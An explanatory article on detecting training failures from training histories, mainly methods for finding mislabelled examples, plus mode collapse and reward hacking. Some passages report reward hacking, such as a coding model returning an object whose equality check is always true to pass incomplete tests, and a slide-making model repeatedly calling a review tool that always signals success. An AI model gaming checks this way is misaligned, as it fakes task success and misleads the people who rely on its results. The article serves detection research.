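# Detecting reward hacking, mode collapse and memorised shortcuts from training histories

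## What is a training trajectory, and which failures might it reveal?

A training trajectory, or training history, is the sequence of values that a signal takes while a neural network learns, such as the network's error after each pass over its data or the probability it gives to a particular answer every 100 steps. Engineers mostly judge a network by how it performs after training, which can mislead them because a network can reach a good final score for a bad reason. It may have memorised answers, relied on an accidental cue, narrowed its output to a few safe responses, or found a loophole in the scoring. Several methods try to detect such failures from the course of training rather than from the finished network alone.

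### How training works

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, its weights. Consider one that sorts photographs into categories. It receives a photograph and gives each category a probability. The probability on the category named by the dataset's label is the network's confidence. The loss measures how wrong the prediction was. It is commonly the negative logarithm of the confidence, so a confidence of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a confidence of 0.1 gives one of about 2.3. Gradient descent then finds, for each weight, the direction in which a small change would lower the loss, and moves the weight a little that way:

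new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, and the learning rate sets the size of the step. Each step normally uses a small batch of examples. An epoch is one pass over the whole dataset, and training may last one epoch or hundreds. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at one point during training. A static measure, or snapshot, needs only one checkpoint, usually the last, whereas a history needs values from many steps.

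In reinforcement learning, the model receives a numerical reward for what it does instead of a labelled answer to match, and the training algorithm makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that earns positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. For language models, the reward often comes from a second model that predicts which responses people prefer, or from a program such as a set of unit tests (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*).

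A rollout is one complete response or one complete sequence of actions. Many papers also call a rollout a trajectory, which is easy to confuse with a training trajectory. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) follows how a model's likely answer shifts within a single stretch of reasoning, not over training. One table heading in *Learning to Present* (2026), a study of a model that learns to make slides, contains both "training reward trajectory", which means a training history, and "48-trajectory run", which does not.

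### Three failures behind a good score

Suppose someone labels a photograph of a cat "dog". A large network can still reduce its loss on that photograph almost to zero by memorising the label, but this doesn't help it classify any other picture. A shortcut is a cue that works across many examples for the wrong reason. In an experiment in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026), a model had to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays, and one of the top concepts it used was "wiring", meaning pacemaker wires and the leads of heart monitors. The wires are a clue that a doctor already suspected illness, not a sign of the disease itself.

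*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that Geirhos and colleagues (2020) count a feature as a shortcut if it gives high accuracy on data like the training data but fails when the data shift. It adds that researchers still have no agreed formal definition. Fresh, correctly labelled test data will usually expose a memorised label, because nothing learned from the mislabelled cat carries over, but they may not expose a shortcut. New X-rays from the same hospital may well contain the same wires, so a model that relies on them will pass the test.

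The second failure is mode collapse, in which a model that could give many different answers settles on a few. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) asked 25 language models to "Write a metaphor about time", 50 times each. The responses formed two visible clusters, a large one describing time as a river and a smaller one describing it as a weaver. Across 100 open-ended prompts, the average similarity between one model's responses to the same prompt was above 0.8 in 79% of cases, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired responses. These measurements were taken on finished models, so they don't show when in training the narrowing happened.

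Low variety can be appropriate, such as when a question has only one right answer. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) therefore defines mode collapse relative to a target, as outputs that are more alike than those of the source the model should match. Under this definition, a model can also be too diverse, and the paper found some that were.

The third failure is reward hacking. In an example from Dharna and colleagues, a designer who wants a clean house rewards a robot for reducing visible clutter, and the robot may then hide things under tables and in the wrong cabinets. The reward used in training is the proxy reward. The gold reward is a better measure of the intended goal, but it is usually unavailable during training. For a prompt x and an output y, Wang and colleagues write the proxy reward as r̃(x, y) and the gold reward as r*(x, y). They define reward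 hacking as optimisation that moves probability towards outputs that raise r̃ while r* gets worse. They connect this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Early in training, a high proxy reward tends to go with real quality, but strong optimisation then leads the model to produce unusual outputs on which the proxy is unreliable.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) reports a coding experiment in which the proxy and gold rewards diverged. The proxy reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete test suite, and the gold reward came from a complete suite. The model could, for example, pass tests without solving the problem by returning an object whose equality check is always true. The proxy pass rate rose to 0.86, while the gold pass rate peaked at 0.49 near step 100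 and then fell to 0.12. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about failed training runs, mentions a reward that rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

In all of these cases the number being optimised looks good: the loss is low, each response reads well, or the reward is high. The cases differ in what is optimised and in what evidence would show whether something has gone wrong. A classifier minimises loss on the labels it is given. A careful second look at the photograph shows whether a label is wrong, and a test set in which the wires and the disease don't always occur together shows whether the classifier has learned a shortcut. For reward hacking, the evidence comes from a second, better evaluator. Mode collapse is harder to detect because it is a property of a set of outputs, not of any single output. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that the collapsed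 outputs are of high quality on the measured dimensions, so no score for single responses can expose the loss of variety.

The failures can also occur together. The slide-making model in *Learning to Present* had a review tool that always signalled success and brought a small bonus at each step. The model ended up calling that tool repeatedly, so the reward hack caused the mode collapse.

### Why a history might help, and why it might not

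Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, argue for studying training as a process. They describe models as snapshots of something that changes over time, and they object to patching a finished model's behaviour without asking how it arose. For example, the image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO". OpenAI responded by adding words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts without telling them, which did not change the bias in the model. They argue that a science of training would let developers predict a model's properties from early signals, intervene while a run is going wrong, and eventually design training to produce the properties they want.

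This is a position paper and does not test any detectors. Its most relevant evidence is also narrow. In earlier work on language models, Biderman and colleagues found that checkpoints from partway through training were better than smaller, fully trained models at predicting what the final model would memorise. That work did not compare a training history with the finished model itself, and they report that the method was still not good enough to predict which particular sequences a large model would memorise.

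A simpler reason to expect training histories to be useful is that examples can reach the same final loss in different ways. Suppose two photographs both have almost no loss when training stops. The network predicted the first photograph's label from the second epoch onward, but for the second photograph it predicted another category for sixty epochs before switching to the label. Their final losses are nearly identical, so only the training history can identify the second photograph as possibly mislabelled.

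The second photograph is only a candidate, though, because it may just be rare or difficult. Late and sudden changes are common in ordinary learning. Biderman and colleagues collect evidence that networks learn simple statistical patterns before complex ones, and that some of the internal machinery of language models forms abruptly. A model that has learned to solve an equation should concentrate its probability on the right answer, which looks like a loss of variety, and reinforcement learning is meant to raise the reward. A detector therefore has to distinguish harmful changes from healthy ones that look the same.

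Adding a training history to detailed measurements of the current network also does not always improve predictions. In *When does a network's training history predict its future learning better than its current state?*, Hofmann and Mäder (2026) tested this directly on small networks. In their main study, they trained a copy of a partly trained network for 100 updates on a new task and tried to predict how much its loss would fall. The baseline used 748 measurements of the current checkpoint. Adding a compact summary of the history increased the prediction error by 21.4%, whereas they had required in advance a reduction of at least 10%. With only six test histories, the result is imprecise (the 90% interval for the reduction in error runs from −91.9% to 8.1%), and they calculate that a reliable test for a 10% reduction would need about 200 or more.

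Their second study forecast a more distant target, the final error of 1,560 runs lasting up to 240 epochs. After 12 epochs, a forecast from the history had an error 30.3% lower than one that simply took the current validation error (the error on data held out from training) as the final one. After 48 epochs, the two forecasts were not distinguishably different in accuracy. Hofmann and Mäder suggest that a history is informative only while the current state is not yet informative about the target, though they acknowledge that they formed this interpretation after seeing the results. Neither study's target was a memorised label, a collapse or a hack, so the finding does not show whether histories help detect those failures, but it is a reason to compare any such detector with a baseline that uses only the current state.

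*Training, learning and inference* (2026) compared thirteen runs of a small language model and found that points in training with similar loss or similar accuracy could lead to different abilities later. This is a reason not to rely on a single number to describe a model's current state, but a thorough examination of one checkpoint may reveal the difference without any history.

### What the signals describe, and what a detector has to do

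Training signals can be recorded at three levels. For a single example, the record might be the loss on one photograph at every epoch. For a single prompt, reinforcement learning for language models often samples a group of responses and records how many succeed and how far their rewards differ. For a whole run, the record holds averages such as mean reward, or the size of the gradients. Averages can hide a lot. Biderman and colleagues cite a 2026 result in which a smooth overall loss curve concealed sudden breakthroughs in separate skills, which were visible only when the loss was split by type of example. The prompt level matters too. *LEGO-RL* (2026) describes a failed run for a coding agent in which, towards the end, nearly every group of responses was entirely wrong. A group with no successes contains no better response for the algorithm to favour.

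The tasks differ as well. One is to find bad examples so that engineers can remove them or give them less weight. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes earlier work that does this with samples that exploit a reward model. Another task is to flag a bad run, and a third is to work out when a failure began or forecast it beforehand. A detector that is good at one task may be useless for another. For example, a ranking of suspicious examples doesn't show when a failure began, and engineers who know that a run is going wrong still have to find the prompts responsible.

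Dating a collapse requires a stated threshold, because a different threshold would change the onset and sometimes whether the run counts as collapsed at all. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026), which studies models trained to reason more briefly, counts a run as collapsed when its average reasoning length falls below a limit (500 tokens on one set of mathematics problems) and its accuracy stays at least 5% below its peak for 200 consecutive steps. *Zero Collapse* (2026) classifies runs by their reward curves, and counts a run as collapsed when its reward peaks at 5 or more and then averages below 1 over the last 100 epochs. The paper cautions that its labels describe behaviour only within the observed period.

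### AUROC, false alarms and lead time

Researchers usually summarise a detector's accuracy with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a random failing run a higher score than a random healthy one. Four failing runs and five healthy ones make twenty pairs of one failing and one healthy run. If the failing run has the higher score in seventeen of those pairs, the AUROC is 0.85. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

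AUROC doesn't depend on a cut-off, but using a score as an alarm means choosing the value at which to stop a run or discard an example. Every healthy case beyond that value is a false alarm. A more sensitive cut-off catches more failures but also produces more false alarms. When failures are rare, false alarms can outnumber true ones even if the AUROC is high.

In *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry*, Naik, Nguyen and Singh (2026) used five epochs of signals and each run's settings to predict which image classifiers would finish in the better half of their group, with an AUROC between 0.983 and 0.998. They still advise against stopping runs automatically on such a prediction. Their target was also easier to detect than the failures above, because poor final accuracy can be measured on the finished model, whereas a network with a shortcut or a hacked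 reward finishes with a good score.

Lead time is the number of steps between the alarm and the onset, so it depends heavily on what counts as the onset. In the failed run in *LEGO-RL*, a consistency signal crossed its warning line at step 21. If the onset is when the engineers stopped the run by hand, the signal came eight steps early. But the later analysis put the end of learning at step 17, four steps before the signal.

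### Two kinds of noisy label

"Noisy labels" can mean two things here. Label noise is wrong labels in the network's training data, such as a cat marked "dog", and is often what a detector should find. Reference-label error is wrong answers in the key that researchers use to score a detector. It makes the score unreliable, because a correct alarm may count as false and a missed failure may count as a success.

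Such errors are easy to make. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a teaching tool for reinforcement learning, includes two cases in which a simulated agent walks into a pit. The written reward makes the pit the best destination in only one of them, so only that case is real reward hacking. The agent's behaviour looks the same in both, and the tool's developers at first mistook the other case for reward hacking. Telling the two apart requires computing the best possible policy under the written reward.

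Large studies often use a language model as the judge, and its mistakes may not be random. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each item and found that model judges matched people less well on responses that people disagreed about. Beigi and colleagues used two model judges to score signs that a model was reasoning about its reward, and had people check 100 examples of each kind of sign. A judge's errors distort the evaluation if its verdicts serve as the answer key, and the training signal if they serve as the reward. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) tried using a judge's opinion as the reward, and the judge wrongly rejected so many good outputs that the model barely improved.

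## How do loss and confidence histories reveal memorised labels?

Wrong labels are the easiest of these failures to study because researchers can change some labels in a clean dataset and record which ones they changed. This record identifies the wrong labels with few errors.

Suppose the cat mislabelled "dog" is one of five thousand cats in a dataset. The correctly labelled cats have ears, whiskers and fur in common, so a weight update that lowers the loss on one of them tends to lower it on the others. These updates also move the prediction for the mislabelled cat towards "cat", which raises its loss. Once the network fits most of the cats, their gradients become small, and the mislabelled one has more influence on the weights. The network can then fit it by using details that no other photograph shares.

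*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit et al., 2017) is the usual source for the view that networks learn simple, widely shared patterns first and memorise exceptions later.

### From early learning to memorisation

In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) measured both phases on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. They replaced the labels of 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the images with random wrong digits. They trained a small network with two hidden layers for 200 epochs, ten times at each noise rate, and checked its predictions for the mislabelled images after every epoch.

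After five epochs, the network predicted the correct digit for 96.3% of the mislabelled images at 20% label noise and for 82.8% at 80%. It reproduced the wrong label for at most 3%. Baygorrea and Gomes define the start of memorisation as the epoch when the network reproduces 10% of the wrong labels, which was around epochs 10 to 12. The network reproduced half of them by about epochs 18 to 23, and 96% to 98% by epoch 200. Accuracy on new images peaked between epochs 3 and 6 and then declined, from 97.3% to 85.5% at 20% noise and from 86.3% to 20.0% at 80% noise.

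The network sometimes predicts a third digit while changing from the right digit to the wrong label. At 80% noise, around epoch 16, it predicted a third digit for 36% of the mislabelled images.

A more extreme run supports the explanation. Baygorrea and Gomes gave every image a label drawn at random from all ten digits, so about one label in ten was correct by chance. No pattern connected the labels to the images, so the correct labels were no easier to learn than the wrong ones. The study's best detection score, which had separated right from wrong labels almost perfectly at lower noise rates, did no better than chance. A training history can therefore reveal a wrong label only when the label breaks a pattern that other labels support.

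### Turning a history into a score

Write pₑ for the network's confidence in an example's assigned label after epoch e, and E for the number of epochs. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, reduce the history of each example to an average and a spread:

mean confidence: μ = (1/E) Σₑ pₑ

variability: σ = √[(1/E) Σₑ (pₑ − μ)²]

Mean loss also averages over epochs, but takes the logarithm first:

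mean loss = −(1/E) Σₑ ln pₑ

The logarithm in the loss gives more weight to epochs in which the network gave the label a very low probability. A fall in confidence from 0.10 to 0.05 hardly changes the mean confidence, but it adds about 0.7 to that epoch's loss.

Pleiss and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, use the raw scores that the network computes for each class before it converts them into probabilities. If zₑ(k) is the raw score for class k after epoch e, and y is the assigned label, then

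margin: mₑ = zₑ(y) − max zₑ(k), over all classes k other than y

area under the margin (AUM) = (1/E) Σₑ mₑ

A negative margin means the network scores another class higher than the assigned label. Some papers sum the margins instead of averaging them, which leaves the ranking of examples unchanged.

Toneva and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, count how often the network loses an example it had learned. Let aₑ be 1 if the network's top prediction after epoch e is the assigned label, and 0 otherwise. Then

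forgetting events = the number of epochs e for which aₑ = 1 and aₑ₊₁ = 0

Examples that the network never learns have no forgetting events under this formula, so Toneva and colleagues group them with the most frequently forgotten examples.

Maini and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, add another stage of training. They divide the dataset into two parts, train a network on one part until it fits the labels, and then continue training on the other part alone. Meanwhile they keep checking the network's predictions on the original part:

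second-split forgetting time = the earliest epoch of the added stage from which aₑ stays at 0

A memorised wrong label tends to disappear quickly, because the new data contain many examples that contradict it and few or none that support it.

### Two examples with the same ending

Suppose a model finishes training with a confidence of 0.99 in the assigned labels of two photographs, A and B. Their histories over five epochs give the following scores.

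| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence after each epoch | 0.50, 0.90, 0.97, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.10, 0.05, 0.10, 0.60, 0.99 |
| Final confidence | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Mean confidence | 0.87 | 0.37 |
| Variability | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Mean loss | 0.17 | 1.62 |
| AUM, if there are only two classes | 2.97 | −0.47 |
| Forgetting events | 0 | 0 |

B's losses at the five epochs are 2.30, 3.00, 2.30, 0.51 and 0.01, which average 1.62. With only two classes, the margin at confidence p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which is negative for B at the first three epochs.

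Mean confidence, mean loss and AUM all mark B as suspicious. The count of forgetting events does not, because the network learns B's label late but then never forgets it. This count detects unstable learning, so it misses a wrong label that the network memorises once and keeps.

A longer history can also shrink the difference in mean confidence. If both photographs stayed at 0.99 for another 45 epochs, their means would be 0.98 and 0.93. B would still rank below A, but among thousands of photographs a gap of 0.05 is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

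Baygorrea and Gomes found that mean loss identified wrong labels less accurately when averaged over more epochs. At 80% noise, its AUROC fell from 0.977 over the first 10 epochs to 0.846 over the first 25 and 0.722 over the first 50. At 20% noise, it hardly changed, from 0.999 to 0.998. Averaging for longer therefore worsens detection most when wrong labels are common. The best window ends before much memorisation occurs, but engineers with an unfamiliar dataset don't know in advance when that will be.

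Variability also depends on the length of training, which probably explains why published findings seem to conflict. In Swayamdipta and colleagues' maps of language datasets, likely label errors have low confidence and low variability. *Learning from Training Dynamics* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2022) instead reports that mislabelled images have higher variance than clean ones, especially in the second half of training. The language model seldom predicted the suspicious labels at any epoch, so its confidence in them stayed low throughout. An image classifier that eventually memorises a wrong label moves from low confidence in it to high, which makes the variability large.

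A test that ignores the labels supports this explanation. Baygorrea and Gomes measured how much the predicted probabilities for each image varied over time, averaged over all ten digits. At 20% noise, this measure had an AUROC of only 0.619 over the first 10 epochs, when little memorisation had occurred. It reached 0.969 over 50 epochs, which included the model's switch from predicting the correct digit to predicting the wrong one. Before memorisation, low variability is evidence of a wrong label, but afterwards high variability is, so the measure is hard to interpret without knowing which phase the run has reached.

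### Detectors that learn from whole histories

A rise in confidence from 0.1 to 0.9 has the same mean and variability as a fall from 0.9 to 0.1, because neither measure depends on the order of the values. Jia and colleagues therefore trained a second network to classify the full sequence.

Their detector is an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a type of neural network that processes a sequence one value at a time and carries information forward from earlier values. Jia and colleagues build it in three steps:

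1. They change some labels in a mostly clean image dataset and record which ones they changed.
2. They train an image classifier on the altered dataset and save its confidence in each assigned label at every epoch. The LSTM receives these sequences and learns to predict which labels are wrong.
3. They train another classifier on the dataset they want to inspect, and give its confidence histories to the finished LSTM.

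The LSTM uses only the confidence in the assigned label, so it can be applied to datasets with different numbers of classes. Jia and colleagues trained one on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 categories, and applied it to other datasets without retraining. To test it on datasets with no list of the real errors, they removed the images it flagged, trained a new classifier on the rest and measured that classifier's accuracy. On Clothing100K, about 100,000 clothing images with many wrong labels, this raised accuracy from 64.2% to 68.2%, compared with 66.5% after filtering by AUM. On WebVision50, a set of images from the web, it raised accuracy from 78.6% to 81.4%, compared with 80.2% for AUM.

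The LSTM's gain over AUM is modest and not universal. On CIFAR-100 with 80% random noise, filtering by AUM gave 31.7% accuracy, while filtering with the LSTM gave 30.1%. Jia and colleagues also examined which epochs influenced the LSTM's decisions on three correctly detected images. The first half of training mattered more, which suggests that the LSTM relies largely on the same early gap that AUM measures. It also used the second half, where mislabelled images have greater variance.

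The LSTM relies on wrong labels in a new dataset producing histories like those of the wrong labels in CIFAR-100. *Learning Discriminative Dynamics with Label Corruption for Noisy Label Detection* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by planting wrong labels in the dataset being inspected. Its method, DynaCor, copies 10% of the images, flips or crops the copies slightly, and gives each copy a random label different from the original's. A copy of a mislabelled image may receive the correct label by accident, but in a dataset with ten classes at least about 90% of the copies will be mislabelled, provided that correct labels outnumber each kind of error in the original data.

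Kim and colleagues then train one classifier on the originals and the copies together. At each epoch they record only the sign of the margin, which is +1 if the assigned label scores highest and −1 if another label does. In the two-class example above, B's history becomes −1, −1, −1, +1, +1. A small encoder network converts each sequence into a point in an abstract space, and DynaCor sorts the points into two clusters. The "noisy" cluster starts at the average position of the planted errors, and the "clean" cluster at that of the original images. Further training tightens the clusters and moves suspected errors among the originals closer to the planted ones.

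Kim and colleagues evaluate DynaCor with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged labels that are wrong with the share of wrong labels that the detector flags. The score is low if either share is low. Across nine combinations of dataset and noise type, DynaCor averaged 87.7% with a pretrained image model and 85.2% with a network trained from scratch. The best competing method in each setting averaged about three percentage points less.

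The choice of cut-off makes the advantage harder to interpret. With the network trained from scratch, AUM averaged only 54.7%, whereas a baseline that also averages the margin, but divides the examples by fitting two bell curves to the averages, scored 82.4%. On CIFAR-10 (ten categories of small images), AUM's F1 scores were 46.4% at 30% noise, 57.7% at 40% and 75.4% at 60%. A detector that flagged every image would score 46.2%, 57.1% and 75.0%. AUM's poor result therefore seems to come from a cut-off that flagged almost everything, and is weak evidence of how well AUM ranks examples.

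DynaCor's encoder needs hardly any training. With random weights, it gave F1 scores of 93.8%, 91.8% and 78.8% on three kinds of noise in CIFAR-10, compared with 94.0%, 92.3% and 79.6% for the complete method. Most of the performance on these tests must therefore come from the recorded histories and the planted errors. Training the encoder for too long can make detection worse. On CIFAR-100 with human labelling errors, DynaCor scored 80.4% with Kim and colleagues' stopping rule but 64.3% when training ran to the last epoch.

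### Dating memorisation in a whole run

The scores above rank individual examples, but engineers may also want to know when a run starts to memorise. Baygorrea and Gomes tested one possible signal, calculated from the confidence of all the predictions. Their measure, statistical complexity, multiplies the entropy of the predicted probabilities (how evenly they are spread) by their distance from a completely even spread. It is zero when the probabilities are all equal or when one outcome has a probability of 1. It is largest at intermediate confidence, when the top probability is about 0.76.

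Average complexity rose and then fell during training. At up to 40% noise, it peaked before memorisation began, and stopping at the peak gave accuracy within 0.4 percentage points of the best epoch. At 60% and 80% noise, it peaked well into memorisation, and accuracy there was 31 and 60 points below the best epoch, so the signal failed where memorisation was most damaging. At high noise, the peak came close to when average confidence reached 0.6, and the experiment couldn't separate that rise in confidence from memorisation itself.

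In *Fisher Rank Inflation*, Bathula and Joshi (2026) instead compute the gradient of each example's loss with respect to the network's last layer, which shows how that example alone would change the layer's weights. Correctly labelled cats would change the weights in similar ways, so their gradients vary along a few common directions. A cat labelled "dog" and a ship labelled "frog" would change the weights in ways unlike those and unlike each other, so fitting wrong labels spreads the gradients over more directions.

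Bathula and Joshi measure this spread with the effective rank. They subtract the average gradient from each example's gradient and work out how much of the remaining variation lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. If direction k accounts for a share qₖ of the total variation, then

effective rank = exp(−Σₖ qₖ ln qₖ)

The effective rank is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and 10 if it is divided equally among ten. If the variation is split 0.9 to 0.1 between two directions, the effective rank is about 1.4. Adding a little variation along a direction raises the effective rank if that direction's share is below 1 divided by the current effective rank, so adding it to weak or unused directions widens the spectrum the most.

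In image classifiers trained with wrong labels, the effective rank rose as the networks memorised those labels and fell after they had fitted them. The average peak was 28.9 for runs without added noise and 97.1 with 60% noise. Shrinking all the gradients by the same factor would not explain the fall, because it leaves every share, and so the effective rank, unchanged.

Bathula and Joshi also rank individual examples by removing each one, recomputing the effective rank and recording how much it drops. In one standard setting, at the epoch with the highest effective rank, wrongly labelled examples made up 95.0% of the 100 whose removal caused the largest drops, compared with about half of the dataset. This share ranged from 69.2% to 96.2% across their architectures and datasets with artificial noise, and was 94.4% for a dataset with real human errors.

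This method uses the training history to identify the right checkpoint, and the ranking then uses only that checkpoint. In several settings, the effective rank began to rise before test accuracy fell. Bathula and Joshi present this timing as a retrospective comparison rather than an early warning, because they define the start of the rise as the point at which the effective rank has made 20% of its eventual increase. Nobody can calculate that point until the run is over.

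### When the learning order misleads

All of this relies on the model learning wrong labels later than correct ones, but it can also learn rare or difficult examples late. A photo of a cat from behind in poor light looks little like other cat photos, so its loss may stay high for many epochs even though the label is right.

Swayamdipta and colleagues give examples of a wrong label and an ambiguous question from WinoGrande, a dataset in which a model must choose the name that completes a sentence. In one low-confidence item, Amy's handwriting is meticulous and Cynthia's is sloppy, and the model must choose who was careless. The dataset's answer is Amy, but it should be Cynthia. In another item, about who can keep hitting the snooze button before work, both names are plausible.

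The paper's training experiments show that discarding hard-to-learn examples indiscriminately can remove useful training data. A model trained only on the hardest-to-learn third of WinoGrande reached 77.9% accuracy, compared with 73.3% for a random third and 79.7% for the whole dataset. On a separately collected test, the hardest third gave 87.2%, slightly more than the 86.0% from the full dataset. These results would be difficult to explain if most of the hardest examples had wrong labels. It is therefore better to have a person inspect examples with low mean confidence than to delete them automatically.

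Some scores are designed to separate difficult examples from mislabelled ones. Maini and colleagues report that networks forget mislabelled examples quickly during the added stage of training, and rare examples more slowly. Bathula and Joshi compared correctly labelled images that had especially high loss with mislabelled images that the network had memorised. The median contribution to the effective rank was 0.00006 for the correctly labelled images and 0.0707 for the mislabelled ones. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one architecture and one dataset with random noise, and high loss is only a rough indicator that an image is rare or ambiguous.

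Systematic errors cause a different problem because a network can learn them early. If annotators regularly label wolves as huskies, for example, many examples share the same mistake. Baygorrea and Gomes imitated this by changing 40% of the labels for each digit to the next digit. After one epoch, the network already gave the wrong label for 21.0% of the altered images. That was close to the 19.4% expected if its predictions did not depend on which images had been altered, so the network was confusing two digits and had not memorised particular images. Some detectors handle systematic errors much better than others. CORES, a loss-based method that Kim and colleagues tested, scored 97.7% on random errors in CIFAR-10 but 5.0% on errors that always replaced one category with the next. DynaCor scored 98.0% and 94.0% on the same two types of error.

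In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained small networks to add two numbers modulo 113 (the remainder after dividing the sum by 113), with some of the answers replaced by random wrong ones. At the start of training, the networks' accuracy at reproducing the wrong answers rose faster than their accuracy on the right ones. This is the most direct challenge to the usual order, in which networks learn the right answers first. The difference was not large, but it appeared with several training algorithms and in both small and large networks.

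One reason may be that the addition rule is slow to learn. Networks on such tasks often memorise the training answers long before they can answer new questions, so early in training, learning other sums does little to help the network learn a correct one. This can't be the whole explanation, because Liu and Lu saw a similar early order on MNIST, where the shared patterns are easy to learn. They attribute it to full-batch training, in which each update uses the whole dataset, and argue that wrong labels can then produce a stronger learning signal per example.

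The MNIST result need not contradict that of Baygorrea and Gomes. In full-batch training, one epoch is one update. Baygorrea and Gomes used batches of 256 images, so their first epoch contained about 235 updates. If wrong labels led for only the first hundred or two hundred updates, that phase would have ended before their first measurement after training began. More frequent measurements could check this guess.

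Liu and Lu also tested a network trained on 80% wrong answers. It answered new sums poorly, but when they kept only the strongest repeating wave pattern in each neuron's weights, the same network answered them almost perfectly. It had learned the addition rule, but the weights that fitted the wrong answers masked it, so a history of output confidence would not show that the network had learned the rule.

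Difficult examples and a reversed learning order affect the scores differently. The last column in this table follows from how each score works, not from a measurement.

| Score | Usual sign of a wrong label | Difficult but correct example | If wrong labels are learned first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | Low | Also low, so a false alarm | Ranking reverses |
| Mean loss | High | Also high, so a false alarm | Ranking reverses |
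| AUM | Low or negative | Also low, so a false alarm | Ranking tends to reverse |
| Variability | Low before memorisation, high after it | Can be low or high | No reliable direction |
| Forgetting events | Many | Can also be many | Depends on whether the network loses the labels again |
| Second-split forgetting time | Early | Later | May still work, since it doesn't use the original learning order |
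| LSTM of Jia and colleagues | History resembles planted errors from another dataset | False alarm if the history looks similar | Likely to fail if its training data had the usual order |
| DynaCor | History resembles planted errors from the same run | False alarm if the history looks similar | Could adapt, since the planted errors would also be learned early |
| Contribution to effective rank | High at the peak | Close to zero in one test | Unknown |

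If mislabelled examples had lower mean loss than correctly labelled ones, an automatic filter that removes the examples with the highest mean loss would discard correct labels and keep wrong ones. Planting a few known errors and plotting their confidence beside that of the other examples would show which group has higher confidence in a particular run, at least for errors of the planted kind.

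## Do training histories find wrong labels better than a finished model does?

In the earlier example, mean confidence separated photographs A and B but final confidence didn't, because the network had fitted both labels by the end of training. The best static methods avoid memorisation in other ways, so histories have to be compared with those methods before we can say which finds wrong labels better.

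### How static methods avoid memorisation

The simplest static scores are the loss and the confidence at one checkpoint, which rank examples identically. They can work well if the checkpoint is early enough, but it is hard to know which checkpoint to use. Baygorrea and Gomes's results at 20% label noise imply that flagging every image whose label differed from the network's prediction after five epochs would have caught about 97% of the wrong labels and mistakenly flagged roughly 3% of the right ones.

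Confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang published in 2021, gets round this with cross-validation. For a dataset that includes cats and dogs, it works as follows:

1. Split the dataset into ten parts and train ten networks, each on nine of the parts. Record each network's probabilities for the part it did not train on.
2. For each class, average the confidence over all the images with that label. This average is the threshold for the class. Suppose it is 0.8 for "cat".
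3. Look at each photograph labelled "dog". If its probability of being a cat is at least 0.8, count it as a likely cat with the label "dog". If several classes pass their thresholds, use the most probable one.
4. Repeat this for every pair of classes. The counts give an estimate of how many labels of each class really belong to each other class.
5. If the estimate is that 200 "dog" labels belong to cats, rank the photographs labelled "dog" by the network's confidence and flag the 200 likeliest errors.

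The separate thresholds allow for the fact that a network may be more confident about some classes than others.

Another way to find wrong labels is to use a network that never trained on the suspect labels. *An Empirical Study of Automated Mislabel Detection in Real World Vision Datasets* (Srikanth, Irvin and colleagues, 2023) tested three such methods. All three use CLIP, a network trained on images paired with text, which turns any image into a list of numbers called features.

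SimiFeat finds the ten images whose features are most similar to those of the suspect image and takes a vote among their labels, with closer neighbours counting for more. It repeats the vote 21 times on randomly altered copies of the images, and flags a label that loses more than half of the votes. Zero-shot classification predicts a class without using the dataset's labels, by comparing the image's features with those of phrases such as "a photo of a cat". It flags the label if another class fits better. The third method, Srikanth and colleagues' own SEMD (Simple and Efficient Mislabel Detector), fits a linear classifier to the CLIP features, classifies altered copies of each image, and applies confident learning to the resulting probabilities.

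### Kinds of wrong label, and other reasons an example is hard

How well any of these methods works depends on the label errors. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2024) divides hard examples into three groups. Let x be an image and y its correct label.

- **Mislabelled:** the image stays the same but its label changes, so (x, y) becomes (x, y\*).
- **Out of distribution:** the label stays the same but the image changes to one that the original source of data would not produce. The change may be small, such as added noise, or large, such as a photograph of a dog among handwritten digits.
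- **Atypical:** the image is rare but valid, such as an object seen from an unusual angle.

An engineer would want to correct a wrong label and perhaps remove an outlier, but should usually keep an atypical example and may want to collect more like it.

Seedat and colleagues also distinguish three kinds of mislabelling. Suppose there are k classes and a label is wrong. The probability that an example of class i has the label j is then

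uniform: 1/(k − 1), the same for every wrong class

asymmetric: pᵢⱼ, which depends on the two classes

instance-specific: pᵢⱼ(x), which also depends on the image

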